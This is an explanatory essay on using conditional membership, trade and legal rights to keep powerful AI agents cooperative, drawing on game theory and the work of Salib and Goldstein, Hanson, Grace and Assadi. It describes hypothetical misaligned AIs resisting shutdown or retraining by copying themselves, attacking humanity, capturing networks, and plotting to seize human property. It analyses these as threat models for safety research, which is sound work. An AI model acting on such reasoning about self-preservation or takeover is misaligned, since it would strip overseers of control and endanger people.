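# Can the threat of exclusion from valuable networks keep capable AI agents cooperative?

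## How conditional membership works, and why power strains it

Merchants, villages and states have often enforced their rules by making access to something valuable depend on good conduct. Members who broke the rules lost access, temporarily or permanently, and the fear of losing it deterred misconduct much as courts and police do elsewhere. Now that AI systems have begun to buy, sell and negotiate with little supervision, economists have started to ask whether the same threat could keep these systems cooperative. Power can weaken the threat, because exclusion hurts those who need the group, and the most capable agents may need it least.

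British pubs offer an everyday example. In many towns, licensees run a Pubwatch scheme to share information about troublesome customers and ban them jointly. The rule in Felixstowe, according to East Suffolk Council's *Nightsafe and pub watch schemes*, is "Banned from one, Banned from all", and bans there last from three months to life. The Morning Advertiser's *Can you ban someone from a pub* (2025) describes a Buckingham pub that banned a man for aggression towards a member of staff. A Pubwatch meeting then extended the ban to every member's premises in the town.

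The banned man had *conditional membership*, meaning access to a network's benefits that lasts only while the member keeps its rules. *Exclusion* is the temporary or permanent loss of that access as a penalty for breaking them. *Community enforcement* means that members who were not themselves cheated also refuse to deal with the cheat, as when pubs the man never troubled turn him away. The *gatekeeper* decides who gets in and who must leave. In Pubwatch the licensees decide, and Surrey Police's *Supporting local pubwatch schemes procedure* forbids officers to do it for them. Many schemes also use *graduated sanctions*, penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious violations. NSW Government's *Removing and banning customers from licensed venues* describes an Australian version in which a joint ban usually comes only after several incidents and repeated warnings. The man's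 *outside option* is whatever he can get for himself once he is excluded, such as drinking at home or in a pub that never joined.

No pub in Buckingham depended on this one customer. Suppose the offender had been the brewer who supplied them all. He could drink at the brewery, the pubs would run out of beer without him, and he might respond to the ban by buying them. A *powerful member* is one who has a good outside option, whose absence would harm the others a lot, or who could take over the network by force or influence. The brewer has all three kinds of power, but a member can have one without the others, and it matters which.

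### AI agents and the multipolar setting

The AI agents discussed here are systems that pursue goals over many steps, deal with other parties, and may hold money or credentials (the keys and passwords that open accounts). Definitions vary, and Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did not try to settle on one in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, but they used four criteria to choose the 30 products they surveyed. Each product had to make consequential decisions with little oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in the world through software tools instead of merely conversing, and cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. The index uses words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention, and the argument about exclusion does not depend on any stronger meaning.

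Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that an agent with an instruction like "go make $1 million" cannot carry it out alone. It has to enter into economic relationships, and exclusion is possible because other parties can refuse them.

Some agents already have a little money of their own to spend. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer puts digital dollars in the agent's wallet and the agent pays for data, computing power or the help of a stronger model without asking a person to approve each purchase. On one network, Base, agents had made about 1,500 payments through a protocol for such purchases by the middle of 2025. A little over a year later the total had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026)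 describes a Mastercard video in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use under set permissions.

On this evidence, today's shopping agents are about as powerful as the man in Buckingham. If a payment network cut one off, the loss would fall mainly on its *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf it acts (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). The principal would then have a reason either to restrain the agent or to fund a new one and try again. Returning under a new identity after being excluded is known as whitewashing. One remedy is a *stake*, money or property that a member deposits on entry and forfeits for misconduct. The harder case is an agent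 whose resources and skills, alone or combined with its owner's, make it a powerful member.

A *multipolar setting* is a world in which many powerful AI systems or their owners act and none can dictate to the rest. Exclusion requires something like this setting, because nobody could exclude an agent that can dictate to everyone. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents in such a world can end up in conflict even if each faithfully serves its own principal, because the principals' interests diverge. They add that greater capability may make such conflict worse, whereas coordination failures between agents with the same goal should become rarer as agents improve. Agents with different principals therefore need an incentive to cooperate.

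### The member's condition

In a simple model, a member decides each round whether to keep the rules. It earns v per round inside the network and would earn o per round outside. It values the next round at d times the current one, where d is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient members. Cheating once earns it an extra G in the current round. The others catch a cheat with probability p and exclude it permanently, starting in the next round.

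Exclusion costs the member v − o in every round from the next one on. Seen from today, that loss is d(v − o) for the next round, d²(v − o) for the one after, and so on, which sums to d(v − o)/(1 − d). The member suffers it only if the others catch it, so the expected loss is p times as large. Keeping the rules pays if

G ≤ p · d · (v − o) / (1 − d)

Suppose v = 10, d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and G = 20. A member with an outside option of 4 complies, because the gain of 20 from cheating is less than the expected loss of 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 / 0.1 = 27. If its outside option rises to 9, the expected loss falls to 4.5 and it cheats, even though the temptation, its patience and the chance that the others notice are all the same. The member starts to cheat once its outside option passes about 5.6, a little over half of what membership is worth.

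Better monitoring would not deter cheating in the second case, because even if the others caught every violation, the expected loss at o = 9 would be only 9, well short of the 20 gained by cheating. With the weaker outside option, detection could drop to about 37% before cheating paid, so a network can make up for poor monitoring if its members depend on it heavily. A member that gains from one violation will also gain from the next if nobody noticed the first, since its position is the same. With p at one half, it cheats for two rounds on average, including the one in which the others catch it.

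A software agent that runs for a single task and then stops has a d close to zero, however patient its owner may be, so losing future rounds cannot deter it. The inequality also assumes that a member compares gains with losses consistently. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved much like the self-interested agents of economics textbooks, and others that cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences. In 2025 they considered the evidence too weak to rely on. The inequality therefore identifies when an agent would have reason to comply, but experiments have to show whether actual agents respond to that reason.

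### Why community enforcement needs witnesses

How much a member stands to lose depends heavily on how many others join in the punishment. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, model this in a society of three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, on average λ times per unit of time. At a meeting, both partners choose an effort a, which lowers the payoff of the person making it by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both make the effort, each gets a. Someone who shirks while the partner works gets a + a², a one-time gain of a² more than from cooperating.

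Ann weighs that gain against the value of her future partnerships. If people discount the future at rate r, one continuing partnership is worth λa/r. If only Bob punishes Ann for cheating him, she works as long as a² ≤ λa/r, so the most effort the pair can sustain is λ/r. If Carol punishes her too, Ann has two partnerships to lose, and the sustainable effort doubles to 2λ/r.

That calculation assumes that Carol finds out. Ali and Miller first require everyone to report the whole truth, then let victims choose what to disclose. They prove that when victims can choose, nobody does better under permanent exclusion than under two-party punishment alone. Suppose Ann has cheated Bob. If Bob tells Carol, Ann is permanently excluded, and Bob and Carol's effort drops back to λ/r because they have only each other. If Bob says nothing, Carol keeps working at the higher level and he can cheat her, so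 he has a motive to hide what Ann did. Temporary exclusion can do better if people are patient enough or the society is large enough, because Bob can look forward to working with Ann again, and cheating Carol would delay that.

This result applies to private dealings, which outsiders learn about only if someone tells them. A network with automatic, public records would be much closer to the case of forced honesty. Whether AI agents will have such records is an open question. Hadfield and Koh note that agents may be able to erase or falsify them, and ask whether a network should permanently blacklist an agent for a violation that may have been an accident.

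Shorter bans deter less, though. In the worked example, the member with an outside option of 4 would lose only about 7 in expectation from a three-round ban, against a gain of 20. The ban would have to last 13 rounds to deter that member, and no ban, however long, would deter the member with an outside option of 9.

### The excluders' condition

An exclusion happens only if the remaining members carry it out. Calderdale Council's *Pubwatch guidelines* (2023) state that a ban has no legal force and gets its strength from licensees acting together. But every pub that turns a customer away also gives up his money. The second condition is therefore that the other members must lose less by refusing to deal with the cheat than they would by breaking the ban.

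*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) introduces the problem with a parable. A tribe hunts together, and the meat per head rises with the number of hunters. The elders decree that anyone who shirks the hunt must go into the wilderness. Uurguu, a strong man with a large stomach, stays at home the next day. He then argues that the tribe should forgive him, because everybody will eat better if he hunts tomorrow than if they drive him out. To his astonishment, they expel him immediately.

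His argument is a good one, but in the model it need not succeed. Each player follows a strategy that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen call Banishment, voting to expel anyone who shirked, anyone who failed to vote against a shirker, anyone who let off such a lenient voter, and so on. A single vote is enough to expel, and the outcast may return after one round. Keeping Uurguu would benefit the whole tribe, but only those who spared him would be punished for it. Cooperation can survive even when everybody knows which round is the last. All of them will shirk in that round anyway, so the others lose nothing from an outcast's absence. This makes the threat to expel believable, which supports good behaviour in earlier rounds.

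But everyone in this tribe is the same. Uurguu himself says that all of them are equally good hunters, and his large frame does no work in the story. The member's condition carries over fairly directly to a tribe where he is not so ordinary. Let b be what each of the others earns per round from dealing with the cheat. A member who breaks ranks keeps b, and with probability p the others catch it and exclude it too. What it then loses is its place in a network that has already shrunk, worth v − b instead of v. Holding the line pays if

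b ≤ p · d · (v − b − o) / (1 − d)

With the earlier numbers and an outside option of 4 for these ordinary members, a cheat who brings each of them 1 per round is easy to expel, since a member who breaks ranks gains 1 and risks losing 22.5. If the cheat brings each of them 5, the gain is 5 and the risk is 4.5, so members break ranks. The tipping point is just under 5, about half of everything the others get from the network. A large member's absence both raises what a rank-breaker can earn and lowers what the rank-breaker has to lose. The formula leaves out the possibility that the others meet and agree to a pardon. If one vote is enough to expel, a pardon requires that nobody casts that vote. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen get similar results with majority voting, but again only among equals.

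Refusing to take part in an exclusion sometimes hurts the one who refuses. Pubs that stay out of a shared banning scheme "almost inevitably" end up hosting the people whom other pubs have banned, according to the Morning Advertiser's *Pubwatch* (2012), and many join as a result. They have this incentive because a violent drinker is bad for any pub. It would be missing if the excluded party were a cheat who behaved well towards those who still dealt with it.

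In other settings, members are all too willing to exclude one another. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen observe that sellers in a market with few competitors would generally gain from expelling one of them. A network that cannot stop its members from excluding a rival who has done nothing wrong gives them less reason to keep the rules, since obedience no longer protects them from expulsion.

### The takeover condition

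Both conditions so far assume that the network's rules are fixed. A sufficiently powerful member might try to change who sets them, so the third condition is that seizing the network must be worth less to that member than staying in on the existing terms.

Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability s and brings w per round from then on, while a failed attempt ends in exclusion and the outside option. Leaving aside the cost of trying, the member stays put if

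s · w + (1 − s) · o ≤ v

Suppose controlling the network is worth 30 per round, three times as much as ordinary membership. A member with an outside option worth 4 should then try to seize control only if its chance of success exceeds about 23%. With an outside option worth 9, a chance of 5% is enough. Good outside options reduce the loss from a failed coup, just as they do for ordinary cheating. A penalty harsher than exclusion would raise these thresholds, if the other members could impose one.

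Hirshleifer and Rasmusen include no such move in their game, where players can only hunt, shirk and vote. They compare the game with Thompson and Faith's 1981 model, in which players are ranked and those higher up punish those lower down. The first mover in that model gets the outcome it likes best. In the tribe, this means that the dictator shirks and everybody else hunts.

Control over the rules is worth having partly because exclusion can enforce bad rules as readily as good ones. In one of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six players would each earn 200 over two rounds if they acted sensibly. Instead, the threat of expulsion makes them follow a wasteful custom in the first round, and they each earn 125. Nobody benefits from the custom, which could have arisen by accident. A member that wrote the rules could choose one that benefited itself.

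A member might also gain control without using force or changing the formal rules, by filling the committee with its dependants or by keeping the records that determine who counts as a cheat.

### Exit, exemption and capture

When one of these conditions fails for a powerful member, the result depends on which one. If the member's condition fails because the member can do well enough on its own, the result is *exit*, in which the member leaves, or cheats and accepts exclusion. If the excluders' condition fails, the result is *exemption*, in which the member breaks the rules and the others keep it in because excluding it would hurt them too much. If the takeover condition fails, the result is *capture*, in which the member gains control of the rules, the records or the decision on whom to exclude.

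One outcome can lead to another. A member that could comfortably leave may never have to, if the prospect of losing it persuades the others to excuse it from the rules. If it stays exempt for long enough, it may in effect become the gatekeeper. The member's condition can also fail for reasons unrelated to power. If p is very low, weak members cheat too, and the remedy is better detection.

Every case that follows, from medieval trade to experiments with AI agents, falls under one of these three outcomes. The classification depends on where the powerful member stood after it stopped keeping the rules, and who could then exclude whom.

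## The case for binding AIs through trade with people

The threat of exclusion cannot deter an AI that expects to lose everything anyway. Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner may copy, retrain or delete it. It has no earnings or contracts to forfeit, so v − o in the member's condition is zero and even a small gain from cheating is worth taking. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving capable AIs something to lose by granting them the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them.

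Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, first posted the article in 2024. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that match or beat people at most valuable work and can carry out long plans. They expect such systems to be *misaligned* to some degree, meaning they pursue goals that people do not want. The systems must respond to incentives but need not be conscious.

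### Why both sides attack

Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40%. A replacement with an overlap of 80% would be worth far more to the company, so it has good reason to shut the first AI down or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI has good reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to computers elsewhere. The police and the government would side with the company, which would put the AI in conflict with people in general. Merely weakening an opponent is dangerous for either side, because the opponent can recover. In the model, "attack" therefore means trying to disempower the other side permanently, and "ignore" means leaving it to pursue its own goals.

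| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

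Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order rests on the assumptions that the winner takes what the loser would have used, that striking first beats defending, and that a war between two prepared sides destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other starting points are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape.

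### Why a right not to be shut down is too little

A natural first concession would be to forbid owners to delete an AI, while still letting them decide how it spends its time. In the article's version of this game, people choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. An AI that obeys while people exploit it gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The result is peace, but it depends on the exploitation continuing, because the AI would do better to attack if people stopped exploiting it.

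The AI's 1,500 comes out of the 5,000 that people would otherwise have taken from it. The transfer has to exceed 1,000 to satisfy the AI and stay below 2,000 to satisfy people, who must keep more than 3,000. If the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer works, because giving the AI even 1,000 leaves people with only 2,999. Nobody knows the real payoffs, so a remedy that depends on them this closely is of little use.

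The promise is also hard to believe. People lose whatever the AI gains from it, so they always have a reason to break it. That reason is stronger if they expect the AI to become more powerful, because a side that is losing its lead does best to strike early.

### Contracts and repeated trade

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein start with a sale between strangers, in which the buyer values the goods at 6 and agrees to pay 3. If both keep the bargain, each gets 3. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, and a seller can cheat just as profitably. Each therefore expects the other to cheat, so no sale takes place and both stay at 1.

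If there are courts, the victim of a breach can sue. After damages and legal costs, a one-sided breach leaves each party with 2. Each party now does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other performs and 2 instead of 1 if the other breaches.

People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would survive a successful attack to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains between them, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. A successful attack yields 5,000 but can happen only once, so trade that yields 3 per round is worth more in total after 1,667 rounds.

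| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, people 5,000 | each more than 5,000 |

Each side now does best by trading if the other trades, but it still does best by attacking if the other attacks, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, in which each side wants peace if it is confident that the other does too. Salib and Goldstein think law can supply some of that confidence. If people grant AIs rights early, while they could still exploit AIs safely, they give up a real advantage and so show that their commitment to peace is sincere.

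The more trade lies ahead, the less confident the AI needs to be that people will not attack. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, the AI should choose to trade only if it is 99.9% sure. If trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds, it needs to be 50% sure, and at 9,000 only 20%. A secure peace would therefore take more trade than the break-even figure of 1,667 rounds suggests.

The article also leaves out discounting, on the grounds that including it would generally just raise the number of rounds required. That is true only of patient players. If d is the discount factor per round, an endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1 − d) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the payments would not be worth 5,000 to a player that valued next year at less than about 80% of this year, however long the trade continued. Larger or more frequent trades would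 make the condition easier to meet.

Another simplification is that an attacker's total is 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it gave back everything it had earned from trade. An AI that had already spent its computing time on its own goals would keep what it had achieved. Only future trade should deter it, so at least another 1,667 rounds must lie ahead at every moment. If both sides can foresee a time when fewer rounds will remain, they can foresee an attack, and each will want to attack first. Reasoning backwards from that time, they would go to war today.

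In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan pressed Salib on what would happen if trade were going to end. Salib agreed that a foreseeable end in the near future would probably mean war now, though an end two million years away might not matter. He also called the model very simple, with two players and no discount rate, and said that neither feature would hold in the real world.

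### Why reputation is not enough

Pubs keep order by sharing names, and AIs might be able to do the same without new rights. Filan pointed out that most purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit, and that sellers behave well largely because customers talk. Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation. But he thought reputation works best in small, close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that elsewhere it builds on law. People will pay a stranger $6,000 for a home battery partly because they can sue if it never arrives.

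He also points out that a company could legally empty the digital wallet of an AI it owned, because the coins would already belong to the company. Such an AI could have an excellent reputation and keep none of the money it brought in.

### Penalties and conditions

An AI with property and customers is easier to punish. Courts could fine it or bar it from certain transactions, as a crooked lawyer loses his licence. Salib told Filan that the penalties could rise gradually from small fines to switching the AI off. He compared the AI to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who puts up with many annoying laws. Bezos could try to empty Amazon's accounts and flee to Russia, but access to the world's markets is worth more to him. This is conditional membership on a very large scale, in which the market is the network and the state controls access to it.

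Salib and Goldstein would use that position to stop AIs from becoming too strong to punish. The law would keep recognising an AI's contracts and property only while the AI did not build up the power to harm people. It could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might also have to log its use of computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Salib and Goldstein would rather withhold rights to privacy and to unlimited copying. Since a violation may do no harm at first, they would base the fine on how far it moved the AI towards becoming ungovernable, and such fines would look harsh by human standards.

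An AI would accept these terms only if they left it better off than fighting. Salib told Filan, for example, that if the first AGI refused a rule that slowed AI progress, both sides would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

People must also be willing to enforce the terms, and the more they depend on an AI's medicines and inventions, the less willing they will be to exclude it. Treating all people as one player, as the model does, obscures this problem. A state can at least punish customers who keep buying from a banned AI, which a Pubwatch can't do. Fines mostly avoid the problem, because trade continues while the AI pays.

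According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark object to AI rights altogether because they worry that rights would get in the way of switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that this problem does not arise for AIs with the legal status of corporations, because a state can dissolve the corporations it creates. For AIs with the stronger status of natural persons, they argue that American law would still permit a reversible suspension, much as it permits quarantine or detention before trial.

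Their reply makes the scheme look safer for people, but it gives the AI less to rely on. If the state can dissolve its legal person, the AI can't be sure that the 1,667 rounds will take place. Alexander and Simon themselves suspect that in life-or-death conflicts, only the rights of natural persons, which a state may not withdraw, would reliably produce cooperation.

### What a war would cost

Both sides also have a reason to avoid war apart from the gains from trade, because war destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the remaining 80%, so each side can expect 40% on average. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. This is the takeover condition from the previous section, with s at one half, w at 80 and o at zero.

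Better odds for the AI would change the terms of peace but not rule it out. With a 90% chance of winning, the AI would expect 72% from war and people 8%, so it would reject any deal that gave it less than 72%. Even an AI certain to win would prefer a deal that gave it more than 80%. The range of deals that both sides would prefer to war is always as large as the share that war would destroy, and it disappears only if the AI can win without destroying much.

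In the Filan interview, Salib illustrates this restraint with the United States, which could seize Guatemala's natural resources with little military difficulty but buys its coffee instead. The article adds evidence linking trade to peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all these examples involve trade between people, who cannot replace their trading partners with machines.

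### How long people would have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three classes. People can reliably control a *low-power* AI however much its goals differ from theirs. Their example is GPT-4, which its makers could turn off instantly. A *high-power* AI could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. *Moderate-power* AIs fall in between, at roughly human level, though they may be considerably weaker or stronger. They have some chance of escaping control, but could lose everything if they try.

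Rights matter only for moderate-power AIs. A low-power AI is no great threat with or without them, and the paper's conclusion about a high-power one is "We are dead either way." (The case that strong AIs would leave or take control starts from high-power systems.) For moderate-power AIs, the model treats war as practically certain without rights, so granting them cannot make it more likely. But it could make the war worse if an AI used its earnings to become high-power and attacked when people no longer had any chance. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which discusses the proposal for AIs that ask for autonomy, concedes that answering signs of misalignment with legal rights appears risky.

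The case then depends on how long trade with people stays worthwhile. Resources alone will not sustain it, because people can sell their land or computers only once. They also need to sell their labour, and AIs may come to do every job better. Salib and Goldstein answer with *comparative advantage*, drawing on the economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion article *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if she gives up less than others do by doing it. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

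Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time. Its scarce resource will most likely be computer chips or energy, and whether it gains from trading with people depends on which. Suppose the article's imaginary AI, which wants only to discover prime numbers, would need one chip-hour and one unit of energy to repair its servers. A person could do the repair without any chips but would need five units of energy to live on while doing it.

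If chips are scarce, a chip-hour might be worth 100 new primes and a unit of energy only one. Doing the repair itself then uses resources worth 101 primes, while hiring a person uses resources worth 5, so the AI hires the person. If energy is scarce instead and the values are swapped, the AI still uses 101 primes' worth of resources to do the repair, but hiring the person now uses 500. The AI would then do better to take the power supply for itself and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark."

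Salib and Goldstein accept this limit to their argument but think it is far off. An AI could ignore the losses from war only if it had cheap weapons that killed people, spared everything of value, and worked too fast for anyone to wreck the chip factories in response. It would have no use for trade only if it was short of nothing, or short only of things that people also need to stay alive. Greater ability could even favor trade and peace, since the better an AI is at what it values most, the more it loses by doing its own repairs, and a clever enough AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. People could also push the limit further off by preparing to cripple chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

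Several economists and essayists doubt that human labour will hold its value for that long. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall too low to live on if technology could replace workers in every task, including any new ones that arise. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage guarantees neither enough jobs nor decent pay, citing how few horses people kept once they had cars. Salib conceded to Filan that if there were far more workers than jobs, wages could fall almost to zero and "everybody dies". He also accepted that trade could fail because explaining a job to a person might be more work for an AI than doing it.

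Low wages would be terrible for people, but an AI gains from cheap labour as long as the workers survive. A cheap substitute for human labour is a more serious problem for the argument. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a model by Restrepo in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. An AI that paid such a wage would save nothing by hiring a person. It would lose almost nothing if people were gone, so only the losses it would suffer in a war would deter it from fighting one.

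The note also argues, more hopefully, that physical tasks may need so much more computing power than mental ones that people keep them for a long time, or for good if computing power stops growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is less hopeful. It predicts that people will fall back on checking and directing the work of AIs, and calls even that advantage "strictly provisional", because AIs that can simulate the physical world may learn to do without people.

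People could also lose their place in the economy while keeping their skills. In one example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people remain better than AIs at the tasks, but AIs become good enough at coordination to run enormous firms. These firms undercut human employers and drive them out of business, and human wages fall to the workers' outside option. In the limit of a very large market, wages fall suddenly. If AIs and people could both see this coming, they would foresee an end to trade, which Salib said would make the war start sooner.

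None of these economic models shows when human labour would stop being worth buying, and the date may differ from one AI to another. Salib and Goldstein avoid that complication by treating all AIs as a single player because, they argue, copies with the same goals would act as one. In a multipolar setting, the AIs would have different goals and could trade with each other. If people shut one AI out of their markets, it would then have a better outside option than their model allows, unless the other AIs shut it out too.

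## The case for binding AIs through law they need among themselves

Salib and Goldstein accept that peace through trade lasts only as long as people have something to sell. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a basis for peace that does not require people to be useful. He asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. Most would want somewhere they could earn a good living without fear of theft. Hardly anyone would look for a nation of short, sickly people in order to feel superior, or compare nations by how their citizens answered surveys about values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care more about being safe from theft than about earning a good living.

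Hanson thought that once robots could do every job far better than people, people would live like retirees, on what they owned. The robots might leave that property alone if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. They would not have to like people, as long as they found the law too useful to damage.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson considers three reasons to fear robots with different values. The first is an instinctive dread of strangers, which he thinks is a poor guide now that trade, contracts and treaties keep the peace between people who have little in common. The second is that richer newcomers will outbid everyone else, and people will dwindle as horses did after the car arrived. But horses had no savings, and Hanson expects that modest savings could support many human descendants if their property is secure. The third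 is war and theft, and here he needs to explain why robots strong enough to take people's savings would not.

### Law as a promise to side with the victim

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted Hanson's idea at first and then worked out how it might work in practice. If one strong AI faced one person, it would take the person's property whenever the net gain from the theft was worth more to it than anything the person might produce. But in a society with law, a thief also has to deal with everyone else.

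Grace's account starts with a group without law in which no member is stronger than all the others combined. The strongest coalition takes what it wants, and the fighting harms everyone. Members can escape this by committing in advance to side with whoever is attacked. Law, in her sense, is a very large coalition whose members have made that commitment. It is community enforcement backed by force, and it can protect a victim who has no strength.

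Anyone who wants to rob the weak must therefore recruit agents who together hold most of the power, and must do so before anyone exposes the plot. Each AI they approach risks punishment for joining and also for keeping quiet, so its safest course is to report them. (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe similarly deterred leniency by expelling those who spared a shirker.) The more recruits a plot needs, the more likely one of them is to report it. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, a plot that needs 500 recruits stays secret less than 1% of the time, while a plot that needs two stays secret 98% of the time. Grace accepts that law would be fragile if three agents held as much power as everyone else combined. If many agents hold power, the number of powerless people matters little.

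Suppose the plotters could somehow change sides all at once and in complete safety. They might still decline, because they would then belong to a smaller group that had just shown how profitable it is to rob a minority. A little arithmetic shows how strong this deterrent could be. Let people own a share x of all wealth, and let the AIs divide it in proportion to what they already have. An AI with wealth of 1 then has 1/(1 − x). If the seizure raises by r the chance that the AI later loses everything in the same way, its expected wealth is (1 − r)/(1 − x). It gains only if

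r < x

If people own 1% of everything, one extra percentage point of risk that the AIs later lose all they own is enough to cancel the gain from seizing it, but if people own half, it takes fifty points. Precedent therefore protects small holdings much better than large ones, which is a problem because people now own nearly everything. The temptation would be greatest early on, although the AIs would also be weaker then and might still want to hire people.

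Grace worries that human societies may be stable for reasons that AIs would not share, such as compassion or a liking for conformity. She suggests looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, including criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression is that the law still protects them considerably, though she had not studied the matter closely. She also notes that it is not hard to rob a minority under the guise of justice.

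### Why nobody expropriates Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi bases his argument on property owners' fear that they could be expropriated next. He estimates that all property in Alaska not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. The proceeds would come to about $3,000 for each of their residents. Affection for Alaskans partly explains why they don't do this, but he thinks the main reason is that owners everywhere would wonder who was next. Many would stop working and investing, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

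He proposes giving AIs the same worry. AIs with lasting goals would have much the same rights as Salib and Goldstein propose, including the right to be paid for their work. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its pay and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but if there were many AIs and none could win alone, rebellion would put its savings at risk.

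Assadi does not think this depends on human instincts, because people have not always had secure property. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers who made skilled hunters share their kills. Bands ridiculed, ostracised and sometimes murdered those who refused. This is good evidence that property rights are not innate, but it also shows that a coalition can use exclusion to enforce a different rule, under which the best producers keep very little.

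Companies would have little reason to build AIs that kept all their wages. On the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings willingly, or that the law could give each company a share. An AI that happily gave everything away would have no savings to protect, so property would restrain only AIs whose goals had drifted from what their makers wanted. Assadi expects such drift sooner or later, and those are the AIs people would have reason to fear.

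### The test of war communism

The main historical evidence for this view comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized land and factories, requisitioned grain and suppressed private trade. Historians call the policy *war communism*. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) gives the following figures for output as a percentage of its 1913 level.

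| | 1917 | 1918 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large-scale industry** | 73 | 31 | 16 |
| **Small-scale industry** | 78 | 74 | 49 |
| **Agriculture** | 80 | 61 | 45 |
| **National income** | 82 | 50 | 38 |

His figures are fairly accurate. Large industry lost 84% of its output, and industry as a whole lost about three quarters. But the world war had caused some of this decline before the Bolsheviks took power. Measured from 1917, national income fell by 54% and farm output by 44%. Wages are harder to compare because, although money wages by the end bought only 4% of what they had before the war, factories were also paying workers in goods they could barter for food.

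Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree, rather than civil war, were probably the first cause of Russia's economic disruption, though they add that nobody has yet written the definitive study. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) found that half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and that the industries the Bolsheviks nationalised suffered most. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut their sowing by a fifth in provinces where armies fought, but also by 12% in provinces that saw no violence.

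The order of the seizures fits Assadi's argument even better than the size of the collapse does. The Bolsheviks began with the estates of the nobility and the church, and peasant communities took over much of the land. From the early summer of 1918, the peasants lost heavily as the new government requisitioned grain and its brigades went on to strip the farming regions of food. By November 1920, public ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers.

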